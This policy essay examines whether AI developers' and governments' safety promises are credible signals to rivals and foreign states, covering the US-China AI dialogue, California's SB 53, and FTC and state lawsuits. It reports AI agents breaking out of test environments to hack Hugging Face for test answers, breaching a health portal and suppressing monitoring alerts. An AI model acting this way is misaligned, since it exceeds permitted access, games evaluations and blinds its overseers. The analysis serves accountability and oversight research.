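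Anthropic's founders may have believed in the dangers of AI from the beginning and later found that customers, recruits and investors liked the company for it. A rival would learn more from cases in which safety concerns and commercial interests conflicted. Anthropic lost a powerful customer when it refused the Pentagon, but in its February revision it withdrew a promise that it thought would leave it behind. Together, these cases suggest that Anthropic will accept a loss on some matters but will not promise in advance to fall far behind its competitors.

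### How much the timing can show

Large AI companies make so many announcements that some will follow a rival's commitment by chance. If a company makes four notable safety announcements a year at random times, the chance that at least one comes within three months after a rival's commitment is 63%, rising to 93% within eight months. The chance that one comes within a day is about 1%. Altman's same-day pledge would therefore be strong evidence of a response even if he had not said what he was answering, while the dates of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks are weak evidence that they were responses.

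A summit, a new law or a frightening test result can lead two developers to make similar promises in the same week, so timing alone can't show that one responded to the other. To tell a response from a common cause, researchers would need companies that saw the same commitment but faced different laws, customers or dangers. There are few such companies, and most of the examples here begin with Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI in a dispute over safety, and the two companies still watch each other closely, so OpenAI may respond to Anthropic in ways that Google or Alibaba would not.

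Companies' responses to one another's products are better documented than their responses to safety commitments. Daily Sabah reports that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. When Anthropic's coding tool became popular a year later, OpenAI put more resources into its own. In both cases, a company changed what its staff worked on. Most of the known responses to safety commitments are pledges, frameworks and proposals, and outsiders cannot tell how much staff time or computing power the companies reassigned along with them.

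Part of that difference may come from what journalists and former employees talk about. A company has little reason to hide a new product, but it may not want to admit that a competitor's safety policy changed its plans, or that it sped up when a rival slowed down. Commitments that nobody copied also get less attention than those that spread, which makes influence look more common than it is.

Internal records could settle some of these questions. Messages from September 2023 could show whether OpenAI's staff discussed Anthropic's policy or the British request first. Training schedules from before and after 30 November 2026 could show whether a rival slowed down, sped up or carried on as planned. Lawsuits have led former OpenAI executives to testify about the events of 2023, and similar testimony might show how Anthropic's competitors used the six weeks.

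## How states read AI statements from abroad

Governments open many of their records after a few decades, so historians can learn what leaders privately thought of a rival. The records on AI will stay closed for years, but those from the 1930s and the Cold War show which kinds of evidence leaders noticed and which they ignored.

Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn how governments judged an adversary's long-term intentions. She studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Signalling theory predicts that officials will look mainly at costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, or at changes in the adversary's arsenal. Yarhi-Milo expected their choice of evidence to depend more on their existing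 beliefs, their jobs and the people they had met, and the records fit her explanation best.

Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, was confident that he could read Hitler's intentions, although some of his ministers pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken. Chamberlain remained optimistic until Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Ronald Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that the Soviet Union had become less hostile.

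Intelligence services preferred to count weapons. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated from Germany's rate of rearmament that it would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939. American analysts sometimes used circular reasoning to estimate Soviet intentions. They predicted future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred those intentions from the predicted forces.

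Even very costly actions did not persuade everyone. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed Carter's view of the Soviet Union, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not see it as a sign of expansionism. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed Gorbachev's concessions. Yarhi-Milo found that neither Vance nor Weinberger revised his beliefs while in office.

On this evidence, a safety framework is poorly suited to both leaders and intelligence analysts. Yarhi-Milo's theory predicts that leaders will be reluctant to rely on abstract evidence such as a rival's military manuals, and a framework is at least as dry. Analysts would probably look first at a country's supply of advanced chips or its models' test scores. But Yarhi-Milo left out public statements that create audience costs, because researchers usually consider them relevant to crises. Her study therefore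 can't show how leaders treat the kind of promise on which most AI commitments depend. She also didn't try to establish whether the officials judged their adversaries correctly.

Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, using more than 18,000 declassified documents to compare Soviet public statements, private statements and actions with the White House's assessments. Actions changed those assessments more than any kind of diplomatic message did. Private messages were more precise than public ones, even though a public threat is supposed to be more credible because it is harder to back down from. A rival might therefore learn more from a confidential talk between officials than from a published declaration. But private assurances can also be false, as Hitler's were.

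### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

Some scholars think trying to read another state's intentions is close to hopeless. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. A government cannot directly observe another's plans, and the declarations, interests and actions it can observe could come from either a benign state or a hostile one. Future intentions are even harder to judge, since the other government may not yet know them itself. Rosato concludes that great powers will go on competing.

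Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to him in the same journal in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Yoder and Haynes later tested Kydd's theory of reassurance on students. Scholars on Kydd's side of the dispute hold that a costly signal can shift beliefs enough to matter, even if it leaves much doubt.

Whether a signal changes a state's decision depends largely on how certain the state needs to be. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is hostile, and the rival takes a conciliatory step that 60% of benign states would take but only 20% of hostile ones. The step is consistent with both kinds of state, as Rosato says, but it lowers the estimate of hostility to 18%. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state would attack only if it put the risk above 25%, so the step would prevent a war even though the government still had substantial doubt about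 its rival.

Rosato's point about future intentions is harder to answer. Patell and Guest call the same difficulty "type shift". Gorbachev could not vouch for his successors, even though Reagan could update his view of Gorbachev himself.

### Promises about military AI

The CSET report on costly signals includes military AI as one of its three case studies. It treats national policy statements and votes in international bodies as ways of "tying hands", which means making public commitments that are hard to back out of. The table covers the main texts from the United States and China.

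| Text | What its authors undertook | What a breach would cost | Public response from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | To design autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Trouble inside the Pentagon and criticism from allies | China uses a different definition of the weapons in its own papers |
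| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | To test military AI, train its users and keep the ability to switch it off | Embarrassment among more than 50 endorsing states, but no legal penalty | China did not endorse it |
| China's position papers (2018 and 2021) | To support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, and to develop military AI prudently | Embarrassment, but no legal penalty | American analysts called the position ambiguous |
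| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | To adopt AI faster and buy it on terms that allow any lawful use | Little abroad, since it promises no restraint | A Chinese military spokesman reportedly warned of a runaway technology |

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review certain kinds before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation in the directive as it is in a company's safety framework. A foreign government can infer that many American officials would have to know about a new autonomous weapon, which makes a secret breach somewhat harder, but not that the United States would go without one.

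The first version of the Political Declaration, which the United States presented in February 2023, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that states endorsed that November left this out. A year later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the same principle. Neither leader could check whether the other was complying, and neither would have suffered much for breaking his word. The statement was still fairly believable, because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. It was therefore better evidence of a shared interest than of willingness to give anything up.

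In its 2018 paper, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. The paper's definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a state planning to rely heavily on autonomous drones could have made the same promise. The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out that the Chinese air force announced a competition for drone swarms on the day China's diplomats declared their support for the ban. In the 2021 paper, China urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. That rule would require the leading country to give up the most, so an American reader could see it as an attempt to restrain the United States.

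American analysts often study the Chinese military's procurement requests to learn what it intends. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, and finds that it was pursuing AI in every domain of warfare. A request for a working system is harder to fake than a position paper, because suppliers respond to it and expect payment. But the army knows that foreigners read its public requests, and it can keep its most sensitive purchases secret.

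Other researchers study what China's army tells its own members. A study published by the Pentagon's National Defense University (NDU Press, 2025) used articles in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, to assess whether Chinese officers overestimate AI or understand its weaknesses. Such articles are probably less useful for predicting decisions, since the writers may be repeating an official line or arguing for a larger budget.

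In the Pentagon's 2026 strategy, department head Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy offered little reassurance, but it did not itself repeal Directive 3000.09, so an official in Beijing could read both a directive that calls for human judgment and a strategy that calls for speed. Yarhi-Milo's research suggests that officials who already distrusted the United States would give more weight to the strategy, while those hoping for better relations would point to the directive.

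Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, reportedly compared the possible result of unrestricted military AI to the film *The Terminator*. China gains by publicly presenting the United States as reckless, so his words are poor evidence of what the ministry believes. The two governments' conduct at international meetings is also hard to interpret. In February 2026, both declined to join a declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain had signed. They may have distrusted each other, or they may have wanted to avoid limits on their own use of military AI.

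### Companies as part of a foreign power

Some of the most direct evidence of how one country's military reads another country's AI companies concerns AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and in 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at an event in Wuzhen, China. Lawfare reported that Ke was shocked, and that some of AlphaGo's moves struck him as ones no human opponent would make.

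In a 2025 dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao measured the reaction to AlphaGo's 2016 victory in more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines comparable cases that an event did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it. Military researchers published significantly more about AI after the victory than the estimate predicted. Xiao calls the match a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

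Xiao also read the texts and found that the authors treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American power. DeepMind was based in London, so they seem to have cared more about its American owner than about where its researchers worked. They viewed private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities", a phrase Patell and Guest quote from the dissertation.

These publications reflect real beliefs more closely than a spokesman's remarks do, because researchers wrote them largely for colleagues. But the officials who set budgets may have thought differently, and a researcher who wants funding has a reason to describe a foreign breakthrough as a threat. Some of the increase may be due to the reports on the future of AI that the White House published in October 2016. AlphaGo was a display of capability, so the study contains no evidence about how anyone in China would have responded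 to a promise of caution.

Chinese officers had reasons to connect American companies with the American government, and they now have more. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. In 2025 the Pentagon also awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. Patell and Guest add that a rival might believe the government and AI companies were closely linked even if their actual links were limited.

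If a foreign state reads a company's system card as evidence of American power, it can reasonably count the capabilities the card describes, because the US government could buy, borrow or demand them. It has no similar reason to assume that the US government shares the company's caution. A card that reassures other companies could therefore worry a foreign government.

A restricted release makes the problem worse. Anthropic described its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview as protection against cyberattacks, but a Chinese official without access could conclude that it strengthened other countries' defences first and left a powerful tool for attack in American hands. Whether officials in Beijing drew that conclusion is unknown. Published commentary from China varies, and the Fudan University researchers who analysed one of Amodei's earlier essays read it as an appeal to investors. There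 is no study of Chinese reactions to the 2026 system cards comparable to Xiao's work on AlphaGo.

Americans read Chinese companies in much the same way. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that at least seven Chinese developers now produce formidable models. It argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats these models as instruments of control and competition.

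Ownership records do not settle whether this is right. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at 338 organizations that had won AI-related contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership ties. Someone who agrees with *Red Lines* could take this as proof that private companies serve the military regardless of their recorded ownership. But the Pentagon also buys from private companies, and few Americans would conclude that suppliers such as Google are part of the state.

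In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. These included testing models for dangerous flaws and being open about the models' limitations. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the commitments as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were making increasingly similar promises. The commitments do not replace the missing frameworks that SaferAI noted, because a signature on a joint text reveals less than a detailed policy would.

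If DeepSeek could not sign anything important without official approval, its signature is evidence about the Chinese government as well as about DeepSeek. A signature from an American company that acts independently gives no such evidence about the US government. American analysts who believe that the party controls Chinese developers would therefore have more reason to study those developers' promises, although a government with that much control could also order the companies to break them.

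### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed foreign governments unusually clearly how far an American company's promises bind its government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they had no plans to do either, but insisted that a supplier could not forbid lawful uses. Anthropic later sued the department for labeling the company a supply chain risk.

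For another country, Anthropic's limits ruled out less than they seemed to. The first protected Americans from surveillance, and Amodei said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The second covered weapons that operate without human control, mainly because, he argued, current models were not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help improve their reliability. Neither limit would stop Claude from helping officers plan an attack that a person then ordered. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had already used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

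A Chinese analyst could still have learned from the dispute that American companies sometimes publicly defy their government and sue it, which is evidence against the idea that they are simply an extension of the state.

But the government did not depend on Anthropic, since it quickly reached an agreement with OpenAI. Suppose that four companies can supply the military with equally good models, and that each has an 80% chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is only 41%. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, it falls to 6%. So a rival can learn little about what the United States will do from the most careful company, and has to look at the one most willing to help.

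The wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon further limits a foreign reader's confidence. The published part bars the Pentagon from using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. The relevant policy is Directive 3000.09, and the department could loosen the restriction by revising it. A foreign state therefore learns roughly as much about American intentions from the promise as it already could from the directive.

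The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's terms is also evidence of its intentions, but only limited evidence. A government that planned to build fully autonomous weapons would have rejected the terms, but so might a government that had no such plan and simply didn't want a contractor to set military policy. CSET observed that compatible messages from public and private leaders can make AI commitments more credible. In this dispute, the company and the department contradicted each other in public for weeks, and a foreign official had good reason to believe the department because it commands the armed forces.

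A company's promise would be stronger evidence about its government if the government adopted it, for instance in a law that applied to every supplier. The same is true of Patell and Guest's proposal on sovereignty in model specifications.

### From an alarming document to a dangerous act

A published document can lead to escalation only if officials abroad notice it, draw an alarming conclusion, and persuade their government to do something it would not otherwise have done. The AlphaGo study documents the first of these steps and part of the second, among military researchers. More articles about AI may have led to more military projects, but the number of articles does not show that they did.

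Another part of Xiao's dissertation uses a game-theoretic model in which states impose economic sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, rather than when it is greatest. Xiao uses this to explain why the United States restricted semiconductor exports as China came closer to making its own. On this account, a country that announces its technological independence too early may provoke the restrictions it was trying to escape. The export controls are a well-documented hostile step in the AI competition, but the United States imposed them in response to capability and dependence. Xiao's explanation of their timing is also an interpretation, and other motives could also explain it.

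Only argument supports the more frightening possibilities. Rosato warns in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on his article, that states unsure of each other's intentions strengthen their forces and alliances, setting off spirals that can end in war. His brief predates modern AI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders might attack a rival's AI programme if they believed, even wrongly, that it would soon enable the rival to disarm them.

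The contributors disagree about whether more information would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows how advanced anyone else is, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners. James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let one nuclear power disarm another, since the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks.

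Their disagreement matters for published commitments because a rival that lacks information will guess. Publishing Anthropic's system cards should calm Chinese officials if they would otherwise imagine something worse, but alarm them if they had assumed that American models were weaker. Fearon's argument limits the damage in the second case if the officials find it convincing. None of the three could draw on evidence from a real crisis.

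### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced that the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of advanced AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts. They are nearly identical, but the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" and put the exchange "in November".

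The difference in names comes from Donald Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes him as writing that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said it respected the American wording while continuing to use its own. Trump's remark resembles the judgements in the archives Yarhi-Milo studied, where leaders put great trust in their impressions of a counterpart they had met. The ministry's reply was a courtesy that required nothing of China, so it is weak evidence of how China views the substance.

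Neither side gave up much by agreeing to talk. The AI passages were part of a larger package that included tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Both governments wanted calmer relations before their trade truce ran out, so they would have had reason to add a harmless agreement on AI even if neither trusted the other about it. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the incident channel in the preparatory meetings, which suggests that the American side had at least some interest in the channel itself.

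The channel will become a stronger signal if either government uses it, because reporting an accident means admitting a failure and perhaps revealing what a secret system can do. For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked several specialists what the two countries might report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country without permission. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

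An attacker could also use the channel to lie. Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese hospital, and officials in Beijing think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If the United States would call to explain after 80% of accidents, but also after 40% of attacks to avoid retaliation, a call raises the estimated chance of an accident to 67%. That might not be enough to calm a government under pressure to respond. If the United States also handed over the agent's activity logs, and would convincingly fake them in only 10% of attacks, the estimate would rise to 89%. But the logs might expose how the agent worked, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

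Direct communication also depends on the other government answering. CSET cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis as a benefit to the United States. The American experience with China has been less encouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Official US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 ended without a joint statement.

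Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks.

By early October the two governments had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. Triolo thought each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The November exchange was the first scheduled chance to settle these points.

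## Legal penalties and outside checks

In the pledge example, a careless developer stopped making false promises once the chance of detection was high enough. Governments can raise both that chance and the penalty. California, New York and the European Union have started to do so by making safety frameworks a legal requirement. A few companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

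### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its strictest duties fall on companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover capability thresholds, the protection of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models the company uses only internally.

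| Law | Main duties of a large developer | Maximum penalty | Start | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 | State attorney general |
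| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | European Commission |

Companies can show that they comply with the European rules by following a Code of Practice, which asks them to write a framework and send it to the Commission. They may publish only a summary, so the regulator can see more of the framework than a rival can.

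SB 53 lets a company decide what to promise in its framework. The law sets no maximum risk and does not forbid competitor clauses. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Rivals could therefore rely on an outdated version for up to a month. The duty to give reasons is still an improvement for them, since xAI and Google DeepMind gave none when they loosened their frameworks in 2025.

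The law may also encourage vaguer promises. Anthropic once missed an exact deadline in its framework, and the state can now fine a company for that. A company can protect itself further by separating its legal promises from its more ambitious ones. Anthropic describes its responsible scaling policy as voluntary and says it meets the new legal requirements through other public documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. Rivals should therefore check which document a promise appears in. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy might not violate the legal framework, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them.

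### A fine measured against revenue

The American fines are small compared with what large developers earn. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of only $500 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in under half an hour.

If this larger developer could release a model one day sooner by skipping a safeguard, and the model added 10% to its revenue, the extra day would bring in about $5.5 million. That is more than five times the maximum state fine, so the gain would exceed the fine even if the state were certain to find out. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, or about 109 days of the extra revenue.

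SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a court might impose a much larger total penalty by counting each misleading statement or each day of non-compliance as a separate violation. A company that is sued could also lose customers, and its executives could have to testify.

The law may do more to raise the chance of detection. If employees who manage the risk of serious incidents have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, it bars companies from punishing them for telling the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. An employee who was supposed to run a test will probably recognize a false claim about it in the company's framework, even if a competitor believes it.

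### Why compulsory promises reveal less

Once the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, having one no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. The lack of a framework is still informative mainly for smaller companies and foreign companies that California cannot easily fine.

However, SB 53 can make individual claims in a framework or system card more informative, because it punishes materially false ones. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that without the law, 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones would claim to have tested a model before using it internally. The claim would then raise the rival's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to 60%. If fear of a lawsuit reduced the share of careless developers making the claim to 30%, the estimate would rise to 75%.

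The effect will be weaker for claims that are hard to disprove. SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects companies that make honest mistakes, but a careless company could also try to claim the exemption.

A careful developer that wants to stand out now has to do more than the law requires, for example by accepting a numerical limit on risk. The law could still make careless developers behave better, even if it doesn't help rivals identify them. In Gan's race model, however, careless developers would offset part of the benefit by developing faster.

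### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that the framework required for such a model. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

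OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

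California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny that his office was investigating, and no official finding is publicly known. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had put its misalignment safeguards in place, this time for models it used internally on a large scale.

If the state took the case to court, the meaning of the framework would probably matter more than OpenAI's sincerity. SB 53 exempts false statements made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for a company that fails to follow its own framework. A rival can test the released model's autonomy, but it would need access to OpenAI's systems to learn which safeguards were running.

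The dispute is also mild evidence that the law constrains developers. OpenAI defended its reading of the framework in detail and said it was confident it had complied, whereas in 2024 it could have told critics that the policy was voluntary. But OpenAI also wrote the ambiguous sentence itself and explained what it meant after deciding to release the model.

### An attack outside the disclosure law

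The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more serious. KQED recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, they then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, which fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, as Politico reported and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* repeated.

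SB 53 sets a high bar for a reportable incident. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. So does harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The category closest to the Hugging Face case covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

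Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report the attack, its competitors might have learned nothing from the report. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without company names. Officials may also share reports with the federal government. The law therefore helps the government respond to accidents but does not let rivals identify the companies involved.

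### Investigations and lawsuits

Other laws cover more of what developers do and say. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a *New York Times* article carried by The Indian Express, reports that the inquiry concerns unfair and deceptive practices and began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack.

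In October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that a careless safety claim in an advertisement could be as risky as one in a framework. A claim about current testing would be easier to disprove than a promise about future models, since a company can make a promise honestly and later change its plans.

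Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. A foreign government may also wonder how hard the agency will pursue the investigation, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget considers more interested in American leadership than in regulation.

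On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) requests court orders and cites cases of AI agents trying to enter outside systems. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, so private groups have to rely on other laws. Because the suit accuses five competitors at once, a rival can learn little from it about which is most careful.

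California itself sued OpenAI four days later. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each by OpenAI's foundation and its company, the penalties would total $400,000. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, and either could cost far more.

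OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published about the attack, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Some of the evidence that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited in the state's lawsuit came from OpenAI's own publications. The company had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company takes a legal risk when it publishes admissions that a prosecutor can use against it, so rivals have more reason to believe them. But other developers may conclude from the lawsuit that they should look for fewer problems, or write less about the ones they find.

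The case also shows how hard it is to find out what happens inside a developer, even with subpoena power, which competitors lack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

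### What an outsider would need to know

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 US election, Miles Brundage argues that developers and governments urgently need ways to prove that their AI work is not a danger to others. He expects companies and armies to cut more corners if they cannot tell whether their rivals are taking precautions.

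Under Brundage's demanding standard, outsiders should be highly confident that a developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident, and that thieves cannot steal its technology and cause one. The developer's statements about its tests, precautions and the uses of its AI should be complete and accurate. It should also have no plan to harm others, and if that changed, outsiders should be able to see the change early enough to respond. This last requirement addresses type shift, which a single inspection cannot rule out. Brundage thought no testing of a model before its release had come close to this standard.

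The evidence that would satisfy outsiders can be dangerous to share. A full account of a safeguard could help someone evade it, and the details of a training run could help a competitor copy it. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Rivals don't get to read the redacted passages, but an investigator might, which gives companies a reason not to lie in them.

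Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence. How much an approval should reassure a rival depends partly on who chooses the auditor. Suppose an auditor would approve 95% of companies that follow their frameworks and 20% of those that do not. If a rival starts with even odds, approval raises its estimate that the company complies to 83%. But if the company can secretly hire three such auditors and publish only a favourable report, approval raises the estimate only to 67%, because a company that doesn't comply has a 49% chance of satisfying at least one of them.

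Brundage also proposes paying people who expose false claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. An employee might reveal, for example, that a laboratory had shown its auditors a different model from the one it was using. SB 53 protects some of these employees and lets courts award legal fees to those who successfully sue over retaliation, but it offers no reward. A large reward could persuade more people to speak, though Brundage warns that it could also tempt them to invent misconduct or leak sensitive technology.

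### Reviewers of risk reports

Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances. The company chooses reviewers who know AI safety research, have reason to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest. They receive a complete or nearly complete report and publish a review of Anthropic's reasoning and decisions. When the company introduced the rule in February 2026, none of its models required such a review, but it was running trial reviews.

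A competitor could compare the review with the published parts of the report to see whether the reviewers found serious mistakes, but it would have to trust them about the unpublished parts. The reviewers would depend on Anthropic for evidence that the report left nothing out, because they could not tell from the full report alone what happened during training.

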